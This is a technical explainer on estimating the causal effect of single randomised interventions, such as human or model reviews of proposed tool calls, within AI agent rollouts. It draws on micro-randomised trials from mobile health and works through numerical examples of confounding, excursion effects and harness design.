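# Estimating the causal effect of single interventions within AI agent rollouts

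## Agent rollouts, randomised interventions and the causal background

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, usually by calling external tools to look up a customer record, read a file, run a program or change a database. At most of these steps, a person or a second model can intervene by checking a proposed tool call before it runs, adding a hint to the conversation, or blocking the action. The causal effect of an intervention is the difference it makes to the result of the task. Methods for estimating this effect come largely from medical statistics, where doctors treat the same patient repeatedly and each treatment changes the condition that guides the next one.

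Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer support, and a reviewer can check perhaps a tenth of the tool calls it proposes. The shop needs to know which checks would change the result. Reviewing an order lookup may do nothing, reviewing a cancellation may save the order, and some reviews may send a competent agent off course. Benchmark scores don't identify the useful checks, because they only measure how often the agent succeeds when nobody intervenes. Reading failed runs can reveal suspicious steps, but reviewing those steps would not necessarily have rescued the task. A trial that gives half the runs full review and the other half none measures the combined effect of all the reviews, but not the effect of reviewing each step. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) proposed deciding at random, at every eligible step of a run, whether to intervene, so that a single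 run contributes many small experiments.

### Basic terms

A rollout is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the first input to termination. Its decision points are the moments when the experiment may assign an intervention. A rule fixed in advance defines them, such as "every proposed tool call" or "every failed code submission". The index $t$ counts decision points, which may be fewer than the agent's actions. In one experiment, Sawarni and colleagues treated all the tool calls that the agent proposed in a single turn as one decision point. The number of decision points in a rollout can depend on the interventions. For example, a review that corrects an early mistake may make five later tool calls unnecessary, so those five decision points never occur.

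The history, $H_t$, is everything recorded before the assignment at decision point $t$:

$$H_t = (\text{task}, L_1, A_1, L_2, A_2, \ldots, A_{t-1}, L_t)$$

Here $L_t$ contains what has become visible since the previous decision point, including the action that the agent now proposes. The harness (the program that runs the agent and its tools) freezes and logs the proposed call before drawing the assignment. Because the proposal precedes the assignment, an analyst can study "reviews of proposed cancellations". $H_t$ excludes anything the agent does after the review, as well as the model's weights and internal activations, which the analysis does not need. The analysis also does not assume that the agent's behaviour depends only on the latest state.

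The assignment $A_t$ equals 1 if the harness applies the intervention at decision point $t$ and 0 if it applies the control condition, which for the shop means running the call directly. The assignment probability $e(H_t)$ is the probability that $A_t$ equals 1 given the history $H_t$. Sawarni and colleagues set it to 1/2 at every decision point, but it could vary, for example 0.8 for refunds and 0.1 for lookups, as long as the harness records it.

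A potential outcome is the outcome a rollout would have under a stated assignment. The effect of a review is the difference between a rollout's potential outcomes with and without it. Analysts can observe only one of the two for any rollout, so they estimate average effects instead. If a fair coin decides which rollouts with the same history are reviewed, the reviewed and unreviewed groups differ only by chance before the review, and the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect. In a task with many steps, the stated assignment must also include the continuation policy, which governs later reviews.

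### Four assumptions

Coin tosses support causal conclusions under four conditions.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome under an assignment is the potential outcome for that assignment. It fails when one label covers different treatments. For example, the log may show $A_t = 1$ for a review that timed out, after which the call ran unchecked. If the operator switches to a stronger reviewing model halfway through the experiment, "the effect of a review" becomes a mix of two effects. In the customer-support experiment of Sawarni and colleagues, the reviewer can approve a call, replace it, or suggest a question for the customer. This variety doesn't violate consistency, because "review" there means the whole procedure, but the measured effect is specific to that reviewer with those instructions.

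Sequential randomisation requires the assignment to be independent of the potential outcomes, given the history. The harness ensures this by drawing the assignment at random. If a human supervisor instead chose which calls to review, and picked the ones that looked wrong to her, the reviewed calls might fail more often than the others even if every review helped. No analysis of the log could fully correct for this, because the log does not contain her hunch.

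Positivity requires that every assignment needed for the effect had a positive probability at the relevant histories. If a shop reviews all refunds above 500 dollars, it has no unreviewed large refunds, and collecting more data under the same rule will not show what would have happened without a review. Very small probabilities meet the condition but leave very little data for estimating the effect. Data also become scarce when the effect involves a long sequence of assignments. If a fair coin decides each review, only one rollout in 1,024 on average goes through ten further decision points without a review, so few rollouts show what happens under "no more reviews from now on". Some designs deliberately violate positivity by ruling out the intervention in certain states. *Nonparametric Causal Inference for Optogenetics* (Loewinger, Levis and Pereira, 2024) studies such designs in experiments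 that switch nerve cells on and off with light, and redefines the effect in terms of opportunities for treatment.

The last condition, no interference, is that a rollout's outcome depends only on its own assignments, not on those of other rollouts. Two agents working on the same live database violate it, because a review that stops a wrongful deletion in one rollout leaves the record in place for the other agent to find. Loewinger and colleagues warn of a subtler case. Some laboratories adjust the probability of stimulation between sessions to keep the total dose comparable across groups, which makes one animal's treatment depend on data from the others. An agent experiment would have the same problem if all rollouts shared a review budget and the harness lowered the review rate once the early rollouts had used most of it. Resetting the environment before each rollout and fixing the assignment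 rule in advance guard against both problems.

### Treatment-confounder feedback

Repeated interventions in a rollout are harder to analyse than a single randomised one, because each intervention changes the later state, and that state affects both the next assignment and the outcome. Epidemiologists call this treatment-confounder feedback.

Suppose a reviewer in the shop notices that the agent has opened the wrong customer's account. The agent then switches to the right account and proposes a cancellation. Cancellations are the kind of call the experiment reviews, and success depends on them. To estimate the effect of the later review, the analyst has to adjust for the proposed cancellation because it is a confounder, a variable that influences both assignment and outcome. For the earlier review, the proposed cancellation is a mediator, a variable through which that review affects the outcome,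 and adjusting for it removes that part of the effect. An ordinary regression either includes the variable or leaves it out, and either choice biases one of the two estimates.

Adjusting for a later event is even worse when a hidden state also affects that event. Suppose that in some rollouts the agent has misread the customer's request, but the log contains no sign of it. A misreading makes a cancellation less likely, and an earlier review makes one more likely. Among rollouts that reached a cancellation, those without an earlier review mostly got there because the agent had read the request correctly, while those with a review include more misreadings. The coin toss had balanced the two groups, but selecting on the cancellation unbalances them again. This is called collider bias, because a variable affected by two causes is known as a collider.

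Feedback can also make a real effect disappear from the overall averages. Loewinger and colleagues construct a case with two groups of animals, of which only one responds to the laser. When an animal shows a certain behaviour, the laser fires with probability 0.8. The behaviour occurs with probability 0.7, but in responsive animals this drops to 0.2 on the trial after a stimulation. Responsive animals therefore show the behaviour on 50% of trials and are stimulated on 40%. In the numerical version, the behaviour adds 1 to the outcome on the trial where it occurs and 1 on the next, while a stimulation adds 0.5 on each. The responsive group loses (0.7 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.4 because the behaviour is less frequent and gains 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 from stimulation. The two groups have the same mean outcome, although every stimulation of a responsive animal has an immediate effect. In the same way, an experiment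 that compares agents under review with agents left alone could find no difference even if single reviews had large effects.

### A numerical example

Loewinger and colleagues tested their estimators on a simulation that shows the problem in exact figures. The version below changes only the labels, replacing the mouse's behaviour with the agent's proposed action and the laser with a review. None of the numbers comes from a real agent.

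At step $t$, $X_t = 1$ if the agent proposes a database write and 0 if it does anything else. A proposed write gets a review ($A_t = 1$) with probability 1/2, and other steps never do. After a reviewed step the agent proposes a write with probability 0.8, after an unreviewed step with probability 0.4. Each step receives a score $Y_t$, whose mean, given the two latest steps, is

$$0.25\,X_{t-1} + 2\,A_{t-1} + 1.75\,X_t + 0.5\,A_t$$

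with random noise of variance 1 on top. Agent benchmarks often give a single score at the end of the rollout; a score at every step keeps the sums short and leaves the logic as it is.

The first step is a write with probability 1/2, and the proportions of writes and reviews then stay constant. If half of all steps are writes, a quarter of all steps get a review, and the next step is a write with probability 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Writes and reviews also form a feedback loop, because a review at $t-1$ raises the chance of a write at $t$, and a write at $t$ raises the score and makes another review possible.

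By the formula, reviewing a proposed write has an effect of 0.5 on the score at the same step. An analyst who sees only the logs has to estimate this effect from data, and the obvious method gives a badly wrong estimate.

#### Comparing reviewed with unreviewed steps

The mean score is 3.2 at reviewed steps and 1.1 at unreviewed ones. The gap is 2.1, more than four times the true effect.

All reviewed steps are writes, and a fair coin chose them from among the writes, so the steps before them have the same distribution as the steps before writes in general. By Bayes' rule, the previous step was reviewed for a fraction 0.25 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.4 of writes. A write is followed by another write with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Because half of the steps at every $t$ are writes, the previous step was also a write for a fraction 0.6 of writes. The mean score at reviewed steps is therefore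 0.25 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 + 1.75 + 0.5 = 3.2.

Unreviewed steps make up three quarters of all steps. A quarter of all steps are unreviewed writes and half have no write, so one in three unreviewed steps is a write. A review preceded a quarter of all steps. Steps that were both reviewed and preceded by a review make up 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 of all steps, so unreviewed steps preceded by a review make up 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 of all steps, or 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2 of the unreviewed ones. The same calculation for earlier writes gives (0.5 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.467. The mean for unreviewed steps is then 0.25 × 0.467 + 2 × 0.2 + 1.75 / 3 = 1.1.

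| Component of the score | Share among reviewed steps | Share among unreviewed steps | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review at this step (worth 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Write at this step (worth 1.75) | 1 | 0.333 | 1.17 |
| Review at the previous step (worth 2) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Write at the previous step (worth 0.25) | 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.03 |
| Total | | | 2.10 |

Most of the gap exists because reviewed steps are writes and writes score well. Another 0.40 comes from earlier reviews, which made the writes more likely. For this effect, the simple remedy is to compare reviewed writes (mean 3.2) with unreviewed writes (mean 2.7), which gives a difference of 0.5.

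#### Regressing on both reviews and both states

A more careful analyst might regress $Y_t$ on $X_{t-1}$, $A_{t-1}$, $X_t$ and $A_t$ together. These are the terms that generate the score, so with enough data the regression recovers each coefficient. It correctly gives 0.5 for the current review, but it gives 2.0 for the review at the previous step, whose full effect is 2.8.

Reviewing a write at step $t-1$ raises the score at step $t$ in three ways. It adds 2 directly. It also raises the probability of a write at step $t$ from 0.4 to 0.8, and since a write adds 1.75 to the score, this contributes 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7. Half of all writes are reviewed, so the probability of a review at step $t$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which contributes another 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The total effect is 2.8 if later reviews stay randomised, or 2.7 if step $t$ is not reviewed. The regression holds $X_t$ and $A_t$ constant,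 so its coefficient for the earlier review omits the 0.8 that passes through them. In an agent with hidden states, even the 2.0 would be doubtful because of collider bias.

Dropping the states from the regression doesn't help, because the current review's apparent effect is then larger than its true value of 0.5. All steps with a review are writes. Among steps that follow an unreviewed step, only a quarter of those without a review are writes, so the apparent effect is 0.5 + 0.75 × 1.75 = 1.81. Among steps that follow a reviewed step, two thirds of those without a review are writes, so the apparent effect is 0.5 + 0.333 × 1.75 = 1.08.

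We can still recover the figure of 2.8 by splitting all the steps at which the agent proposed a write by the coin toss, then comparing the scores one step later without adjusting for anything that happened in between. The mean score is 3.85 after a review and 1.05 without one. This works because the analysis conditions only on what was known before the toss. The same method does not work without changes for two reviews in a row, because the second assignment depends on a state that the first has already changed.

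### Where the methods come from

Loewinger and colleagues trace the bias from feedback to a 1986 paper by the epidemiologist James Robins on mortality among workers with long exposure to a hazard. Workers in poor health tend to leave the job, which ends their exposure, so the people with the longest exposure can look deceptively healthy. Employment corresponds to the proposed write here: past exposure affects it, and it governs future exposure and predicts death. Robins and others later developed marginal structural models, which describe the mean potential outcome as a function of the sequence of treatments. Analysts commonly fit them by inverse probability weighting, which weights each observation in proportion to one over the probability of the assignments it received. In the weighted data the state no longer predicts the treatment, so analysts don't have to hold it constant and the mediating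 path stays open. However, the probabilities multiply, so after twenty fair coin tosses a single observation has a weight of about a million. In 2007 Neugebauer and colleagues introduced history-restricted models, which consider only the latest few assignments. The experimental design comes from mobile health. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015), in *Micro-Randomized Trials*, described trials that repeatedly randomise the components of a phone-based intervention for the same person, to learn which components help and when. In an example from *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing such designs, a phone asks a smoker about the current urge to smoke and then sends a supportive prompt with probability 0.5, but never while the person is driving. The outcome is a lapse within the next three hours. The trial of an app called HeartSteps ran for 42 days and, according to the review *Evaluation Methods Applied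 to Digital Health Interventions*, could randomise each participant up to 210 times.

Neuroscientists had meanwhile been running similar experiments, called "closed-loop" studies, in which a laser can fire only when the animal does something specific. In the data that Loewinger and colleagues reanalysed, the laser fired with probability 0.75 whenever a mouse took up a target pose, and sessions averaged about 3,600 trials. According to them, nobody had yet applied a formal causal framework to these behavioural studies. In 2026, several papers applied causal methods to AI agents. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a causal model in which one changes a step and lets the agent decide everything downstream again. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) compares security agents that receive a targeted message partway through a run with agents that receive a placebo message, to separate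 the effect of the information from that of the interruption. Sawarni and colleagues applied the micro-randomised trial to agents, repeatedly randomising within each rollout whether tool calls were reviewed or code received adversarial feedback.

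## Deciding which effect to estimate

A log of randomised rollouts contains information about many effects. The shop could use it to find out what a review does to the next tool call, what it does to the whole task while other reviews continue, or what would happen if reviewers checked every cancellation. These effects can differ in size and even in sign. The analyst specifies which one to estimate by choosing the outcome, the continuation policy, the group of decision points, and the distribution of histories to average over.

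### Proximal and distal outcomes

An analyst can measure the outcome soon after the decision point (a proximal outcome) or at the end of the rollout (a distal outcome). *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) gives the example of phone prompts to exercise, where the proximal outcome is the number of steps a person takes in the next 30 minutes and the distal outcome is a lasting habit. For a reviewed cancellation in the shop, the proximal outcome might be whether the database accepts the call, and the distal outcome might be whether the customer ends up with what they asked for.

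Each decision point has its own proximal outcome, but a rollout has only one distal outcome, and everything that happens after the review adds noise to the distal outcome. The effect on a proximal outcome therefore usually takes fewer rollouts to estimate, but it can leave out most of the intervention's effect. In the numerical example, a review adds 0.5 to the score at the same step and 2.8 to the score one step later. A proximal outcome can also overstate the intervention's benefit. For example, if a reviewer corrects the order number in a cancellation that the customer never requested, the tool call improves but the task still fails.

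The proximal outcome must also be defined for every rollout. "Whether the next tool call succeeds" is undefined if the review leads the agent to finish without another call, and dropping those rollouts would select on something the review affected. "Whether a tool returns an error in the next three turns" is defined for every rollout if a finished rollout counts as no error.

Effects don't always fade with time. Qian estimated that early activity suggestions in HeartSteps had a larger effect on habits at the end of the trial than late ones did. Sawarni and colleagues used only distal outcomes in their agent experiments: task success, a score for how closely the run met the task's requirements, and whether the agent broke a rule.

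For yes-or-no outcomes, the analyst also has to choose a scale for the effect. Sawarni and colleagues report differences in probability, while *Estimating time-varying causal excursion effect in mobile health with binary outcomes* (Qian, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) uses the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. On the ratio scale, a review that cuts failures from 4% to 2% has the same effect as one that cuts them from 40% to 20%, although the second prevents ten times as many failures.

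### Three effects and their continuation policies

A review changes what the agent proposes later, so its effect on the final outcome depends on what reviewers do with those later proposals. Sawarni and colleagues write $Y_t(a;\pi)$ for the final outcome of a rollout that has its actual history up to decision point $t$, receives assignment $a$ there, and follows the continuation policy $\pi$ from then on. The blip at history $h$ is

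$$b(h;\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_t(1;\pi) - Y_t(0;\pi) \mid H_t = h\,\right]$$

The two most important continuation policies are the experiment's own assignment rule, $g$, which keeps randomizing whether to intervene at later decision points, and $\pi_0$, which never intervenes again.

The blip $b(h;g)$ is the effect of an intervention, such as a review, when later interventions are still randomised. It is the easiest effect to estimate, because every rollout in the experiment already follows $g$ after the decision point. The blip $b(h;\pi_0)$ is the effect when no interventions follow. Few rollouts go long without another review, so estimating this blip usually requires a model.

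The third effect is the policy gain. It concerns a rule that governs the rollout from beginning to end. For a group $G$ of histories, such as all those in which the agent proposes a cancellation, let $\pi_G$ be the policy that intervenes whenever the history belongs to $G$ and at no other time. With $V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[Y(\pi)]$ for the expected outcome when policy $\pi$ applies throughout, the policy gain is

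$$\Delta(G) = V(\pi_G) - V(\pi_0)$$

In the numerical example, the value of reviewing a write depends on the continuation. The review is worth 2.7 at the next step if nobody reviews that step. Later reviews add to this value because another write follows a reviewed write with probability 0.8 and an unreviewed one with probability 0.4, and each review of that later write adds 0.5.

| What happens to a write at the next step | Chance of a review there after a reviewed write | The same after an unreviewed write | Value of the extra reviews | Effect of the earlier review |
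|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| A fair coin decides | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Someone always reviews it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.9 |

The three figures are close because a review adds only 0.5 at its own step. If it added 3, the same calculation would give 2.7, 3.3 and 3.9. The order can also reverse when a later review would catch the same mistake. An early review then adds the most if nobody reviews anything afterwards, and it may add nothing if reviewers check every later call.

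### Averaging over a group of decision points

A complete history includes the whole conversation and rarely occurs twice, so analysts usually report averages over a group $G$. They can define the group by the proposed tool, the stage of the task or the number of earlier errors, and groups may overlap or nest. The definition may use only what the log contained before the assignment. "Calls that the reviewer corrected" is not a valid group, because corrections occur only after an assignment to review, so the group has no unreviewed calls.

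Sawarni and colleagues define the group average as a ratio of two expected sums:

$$\tau(G;\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_g[B_G(\pi)]}{\mathbb{E}_g[N_G]}$$

Here $B_G(\pi)$ is the sum of the blips $b(H_t;\pi)$ over a rollout's decision points in $G$, and $N_G$ is the number of those decision points. The subscript $g$ means that both expectations are over rollouts from the experiment. The result is an average per decision point, so a rollout with many decision points in $G$ counts for more than one with few.

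Suppose half the shop's rollouts are quick, with two database writes each, and reviewing any of those writes raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. In the other half, the agent struggles and makes eight writes, and reviewing them has no effect. The group average for writes is (0.5 × 2 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8) = 0.02. Averaging within each rollout and then across rollouts would give 0.05. The shop pays for each review, so it needs the 0.02 figure if it plans to pick writes at random from all rollouts. The 0.05 figure would suit a shop that reviews one randomly chosen write per rollout.

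Mobile-health trials have less trouble with this because their schedules usually fix the number of decision points, so the analyst can weight each one equally. In an agent rollout, the reviews themselves can change the number of decision points. If a higher review rate shortened the struggling rollouts from eight writes to four, the group average would rise from 0.02 to 0.033, even though no single review had become more useful.

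The experiment's assignment rule also affects which histories occur. When a coin flip decides whether each call is reviewed, about half of the earlier calls in a typical history have been reviewed. The formula averages over such histories even when $\pi$ is $\pi_0$, so $\tau(G;\pi_0)$ is the effect of a last review in a rollout that has usually had several already.

### Why single-step effects do not add up

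Adding up the blips at each decision point gives the wrong effect for reviewing every call when reviews duplicate or reinforce one another. For example, a task might have three decision points, with a review at any of them catching the same mistake. If the chance of success is 0.5 without a review and 0.9 with one or more, reviewing all three calls raises it by 0.4, the same as reviewing one.

If no later reviews follow, a review at the first decision point adds 0.4. A review at the second adds 0.4 if the first was not reviewed and nothing otherwise, so it adds 0.2 on average when fair coin flips assign the reviews. A review at the third adds 0.1 on average. These blips sum to 0.7, well above the true gain. If later reviews are randomised instead, a review at any point adds 0.4 only when neither of the other two points is reviewed, which happens a quarter of the time. Each blip is then 0.1,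 and their sum of 0.3 is too low.

The effects add up correctly if the analyst changes one decision at a time. Start with no reviews and introduce the new policy from the last decision point backwards. Reviewing the third call gains 0.4. Adding the second gains nothing, because the third review would have caught the mistake anyway, and the same goes for the first. In general,

$$\Delta(G) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\sum_t \pi_G(H_t)\, b(H_t;\pi_G)\right]$$

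The histories here come from rollouts without interventions, and the blips are defined with the new policy governing everything afterwards. An experiment that assigns interventions by coin toss doesn't directly provide either the histories or the blips. Sawarni and colleagues use a similar sum that starts from the experiment's own rule instead of $\pi_0$.

A policy can also fail to create the situations in which it would act. In Sawarni and colleagues' coding experiment, one group consists of decision points at which the agent has already received adversarial feedback during the run. Further feedback may well have an effect there, but a policy that intervenes only in this group never makes a first intervention, so its gain is zero by definition.

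### Excursion effects

The blip with later interventions still randomised is closely related to the causal excursion effect, which Boruvka and colleagues introduced in mobile health in 2018. An excursion is a short departure from the trial's schedule. For example, *Notifications to Improve Engagement With an Alcohol Reduction App*, a trial protocol, describes an app that randomises whether to send a message at 8 pm, and the outcome is whether the user opens the app within the hour. The excursion effect for one evening compares the outcome if a message is certain to be sent with the outcome if none is sent, when the user has followed the random schedule up to the day before.

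For a proximal outcome $Y_t$ the effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_t(A_1,\ldots,A_{t-1},1) - Y_t(A_1,\ldots,A_{t-1},0) \mid S_t = s,\; I_t = 1\,\right]$$

The capital letters $A_1, \ldots, A_{t-1}$ are the assignments the trial happened to produce. The analyst chooses $S_t$, a summary of the history, such as the time of day or the previous assignment. It can be empty. The condition $I_t = 1$ limits the comparison to moments when the design allowed a message.

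*Discussion of 'Estimating time-varying causal excursion effect in mobile health'* (Guo, Richardson and Robins, 2021) defines an excursion effect by two features: it compares two treatment plans that depart from the trial's protocol from some moment on, and it averages over the treatments that came before. The paper shows that epidemiologists had been estimating such effects from medical records by treating each date as the start of a new trial. In its example, every woman without hormone treatment in the past year can enter a hypothetical trial of hormones and breast cancer, and a year later she can enter another. The designer of such a trial also has to choose a continuation, either stopping hormones after a year or taking them throughout.

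Qian's distal version keeps the trial's random schedule after the excursion as well as before it. Where the intervention is always available, the effect in the notation used here is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_t(1;g) - Y_t(0;g) \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

If $S_t$ is the complete history, this is the blip $b(h;g)$. If $S_t$ records only whether the history belongs to $G$, it is the average of those blips over $G$ at decision point $t$. The distal effect includes the intervention's effect on later opportunities to intervene. Suppose, as in one of Qian's examples, that an early review directly raises success by 0.10 but makes a second decision point 40 percentage points less likely. If the experiment reviews half of the calls at second decision points, and each of those reviews raises success by 0.20, the distal effect of the early review is 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.06.

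The argument for excursion effects is that they need few parameters. Twenty binary decision points allow more than a million treatment sequences, and mobile-health trials have hundreds of decision points. Qian argues that models of whole sequences, or of the effect of one treatment followed by no further treatment (a "blip"), would need more parameters than the data can support unless the analyst makes strong assumptions. An excursion effect changes one decision and leaves the rest to the trial's randomisation, so a single number, or a straight line over time, can summarise it.

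### The dependence on the assignment rule

This economy makes the effect depend on the coins. Guo and colleagues give an example with two treatments and a bad outcome. The outcome has a probability of 25% if the second treatment is absent, with or without the first. The second treatment alone lowers it to about 9%, but after a first treatment it raises it to about 68%. Let $\theta$ be the probability with which the trial assigns each treatment. When the second treatment is given, the bad outcome has a probability of

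$$\frac{1}{4}\left\{\frac{1-\theta}{e} + \theta e\right\}$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. At $\theta = 0.1$ this is 15%, so the second treatment seems to protect. At $\theta = 0.5$ it is 39%, and the same treatment seems harmful. The sign changes at $\theta = 1/(1+e)$, about 0.27, where the excursion effect is exactly zero. The effects given the first treatment do not change with $\theta$ at all.

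Guo and colleagues describe how this could mislead a careful team. The team pilots the treatment at a low rate and finds that it works, then raises the rate and finds that it does harm, even though neither the participants nor the treatment has changed.

Changing the treatment probabilities can also reverse comparisons between contexts. In a second version of the example, the effect also varies with a characteristic $X$ that the treatments don't influence. With treatment probabilities of 10%, the paper's formula gives a bad outcome from the second treatment in 11% of cases at $X = -1$ and 19% at $X = 1$. With probabilities of 90%, the figures are 79% and 44%. An experimenter looking for the best context for the treatment would choose $X = -1$ after a trial with the 10% probabilities and $X = 1$ after a trial with the 90% probabilities.

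In *Rejoinder*, Qian, Yoo and colleagues (2021) accept that the effect depends on the protocol. In the original paper, they defend estimating it because it reveals the contexts in which treatment does more or less, and so shows how to improve the protocol now in use. Guo and colleagues quote this defence, reply that they can't see how it would work in practice, and offer the story of the pilot.

Loewinger and colleagues point out that every method that averages over earlier treatments has the same dependence. They also prove that, for their version of the effect, if the treatment never changes any individual's outcome, the excursion effect is zero under any protocol. A nonzero excursion effect therefore means that the treatment changes the outcome for at least one individual. But the effect can also be zero when the treatment does change outcomes, as it is at $\theta = 0.27$. Guo and colleagues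 note that blips conditional on the complete history allow a stronger conclusion, because if all of them are zero, no treatment policy affects the average outcome.

Both sides are right, but about different uses of the effect. Suppose an experimenter raises the intervention probability by the same small amount at every decision point in $G$. To a first approximation, the expected final outcome changes by that amount times the expected sum of the blips $b(H_t;g)$ over $G$, which is the numerator of $\tau(G;g)$. The effect is useful for small adjustments to the current rule because it depends on that rule. This result requires a distal outcome. In the first example of Guo and colleagues, the second treatment looks beneficial for any $\theta$ below 0.27, but if the team raises both probabilities together, the bad outcome is rarest at about $\theta = 0.13$. First treatments do harm by making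 second treatments dangerous, and above that value the harm outweighs the benefit. The excursion effect of the second treatment does not include this harm.

This dependence causes errors when someone applies an estimate to a different assignment rule. Qian's formula for people who tire of repeated prompts also suits an agent that gets distracted by reviews. If each review raises the outcome by $\beta$, each pair of consecutive reviews lowers it by $\alpha$, and the experiment reviews every call with probability $p$, then a review in the middle of the rollout has an excursion effect of $\beta - 2\alpha p$. With $\beta = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 0.08$, a laboratory that reviews half of all calls would find an effect of 2 percentage points, while a laboratory that reviews a tenth of calls would find 8.4 with the same agent and reviewer. Sawarni and colleagues propose leaderboards of "decision impact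 scores", which rank types of decision by the expected effect of intervening there. These scores are comparable only if the experiments behind them used similar assignment probabilities.

Experimenters can limit the problem by publishing the assignment probabilities, randomising at about the rate they expect in deployment, or reporting separate effects for histories with and without recent interventions. Estimating $b(h;\pi_0)$ at complete histories removes the dependence on the experiment's assignment rule, but averaging over a group of histories brings part of it back, because the rule affects how often each history occurs. The policy gain doesn't depend on the rule, since it is defined using only $\pi_G$ and $\pi_0$, but estimating it from randomised rollouts takes stronger assumptions or more data.

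### Matching questions to effects

| Question | Effect to estimate |
|---|---|
| Where should one extra review go while other reviews continue as in the experiment? | $\tau(G;g)$ on the final outcome, compared across groups |
| Where should the only review of a rollout go? | $\tau(G;\pi_0)$, with $G$ limited to histories without an earlier review |
| Should the shop adopt a rule such as "review every cancellation"? | The policy gain $\Delta(G)$ |
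| Does the intervention do anything straight away? | An excursion effect on a proximal outcome |
| At which kinds of step could a review prevent failures? | Blips on the final outcome, compared across kinds of step |

A shop that can review only one call per rollout must also decide whether to use the review now or wait for a better call. The blip isn't enough to decide this, because it measures the value of a review once the rollout has reached a suitable call. If reviewing a cancellation is worth 10 points and reviewing an address change is worth 6, waiting for a cancellation makes sense only if one is likely to come. A complete plan for using the review is a policy, and the shop can compare workable plans by their policy gains. A plan such as "review the first cancellation or, failing that, the last address change before the agent finishes" isn't workable, because the harness would have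 to identify the last address change before seeing the rest of the rollout.

The policy gain is an average per rollout, but the work a rule creates depends on how many reviews it triggers. If reviewing every cancellation raises the success rate by 3 percentage points and triggers an average of 0.6 reviews per rollout, the gain is 5 percentage points per review. The review count has to come from rollouts under the new rule, because agents whose cancellations are reviewed may propose more or fewer of them than they did in the experiment.

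Sawarni and colleagues also suggest using blips for attribution, which means finding the decisions that contributed to a failure or a success. A large positive blip for cancellations shows that reviewers can prevent failures at that point, but the agent may have gone wrong earlier, with the reviewer repairing that mistake at the cancellation. A small blip doesn't show that the agent's decision was correct either. The reviewer in their customer-support experiment could read the conversation but could not query the database, so it might have approved a wrong call that looked right.

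Even a precise average effect does not show whether the intervention would have prevented a particular failure. Suppose that 60 of 100 rollouts succeed when nobody reviews the cancellation and 70 of 100 succeed when someone does. If reviews never do harm, a review would have prevented 10 of the 40 failures. But reviews could instead have prevented all 40 failures and ruined 30 of the 60 successes, which also gives 70 successes. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases, because no rollout is observed both with and without the review. Estimating the effect for a single complete history would not distinguish them either, because the agent's later steps still vary at random and the blip averages over them.

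## Designing the randomisation

Once the team has chosen an effect to estimate, its harness has to produce data that make the estimate possible. The order of operations at each decision point matters, because an analyst can rarely correct a mistake in that order after the rollouts have finished.

### The procedure

The experimenter first writes the eligibility rule as a program that reads the history and returns yes or no. The result must not depend on the coming coin toss. An operator who logs only the reviewed calls has no comparison group. If the operator later builds one by picking out unreviewed calls that "deserved" a review, the known results can influence the choice. The rule also determines how often the coin is tossed. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015), in *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*, planned five decision points a day for the activity suggestions in HeartSteps, but they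 suggest one every two minutes for an app that warns recovering drinkers near a liquor store. If a review can help an agent only before a database write, it makes little sense to toss the coin at every turn.

At an eligible point, the harness freezes and logs the agent's proposed action before it draws the assignment. Logging only the calls that run can make reviews appear much more effective than they are. Suppose 30 of 100 reviewed cancellations are wrong, and the reviewer replaces 20 of those with a lookup but rescues none of the tasks. The log then contains 80 reviewed cancellations with 70 successes, or 87.5%, against 70% for unreviewed ones. A similar error arises if the agent learns that a review is coming and revises its proposal, because the reviewed and unreviewed cancellations are no longer the same kind of call.

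The harness then draws the assignment separately for each decision point. Programmers often fix the seed of a random number generator so that they can repeat a run. If the harness resets the generator to the same seed at the start of every rollout, all rollouts get the same sequence of assignments, and the third call gets a review in every rollout or in none. Using a single generator for the whole experiment avoids this. The agent must not see the draws for later decision points.

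The harness then logs the assignment, the probability it used and the full history. The analyst needs the probabilities to correct for varying review rates, which can otherwise look like an effect of the reviews. For example, an agent might make equal numbers of refunds and lookups. Refunds succeed 60% of the time and get a review with probability 0.8, while lookups succeed 90% of the time and get one with probability 0.1. Even if reviews do nothing, the success rate is 63% at reviewed points and 85% at unreviewed ones. If the harness shortens old messages to fit the model's context, the log should contain both the original messages and the shortened version that the agent read.

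The rollout then continues to its normal end, with a new draw at each later decision point. A supervisor who turns off reviews after the first correction, or stops rollouts that look hopeless, replaces the planned continuation policy with an unrecorded one. Step limits should also be decided in advance. Sawarni and colleagues capped their customer-support rollouts at 100 steps, and under any such cap, a review that uses up a step can hurt the agent simply by leaving it fewer steps for the task. Crashes should count as failures, because if interventions cause some of them, discarding or rerunning the crashed rollouts hides part of the harm.

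Finally, the scorer should not take the assignments into account. A program that inspects the final database meets this requirement automatically. A human or model that grades the transcript may be more lenient after reading that a reviewer fixed the order number, so the grader should see only the final state or a transcript without the review messages. Missing scores can also bias the comparison. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) randomised 25 psychotherapy students among four review activities after each practice conversation with a simulated patient. The students completed 171 practices but rated the usefulness of the activity after only 91. If students who disliked an activity skipped the rating more often, the remaining ratings overstate how useful students found it.

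### Choosing the control condition

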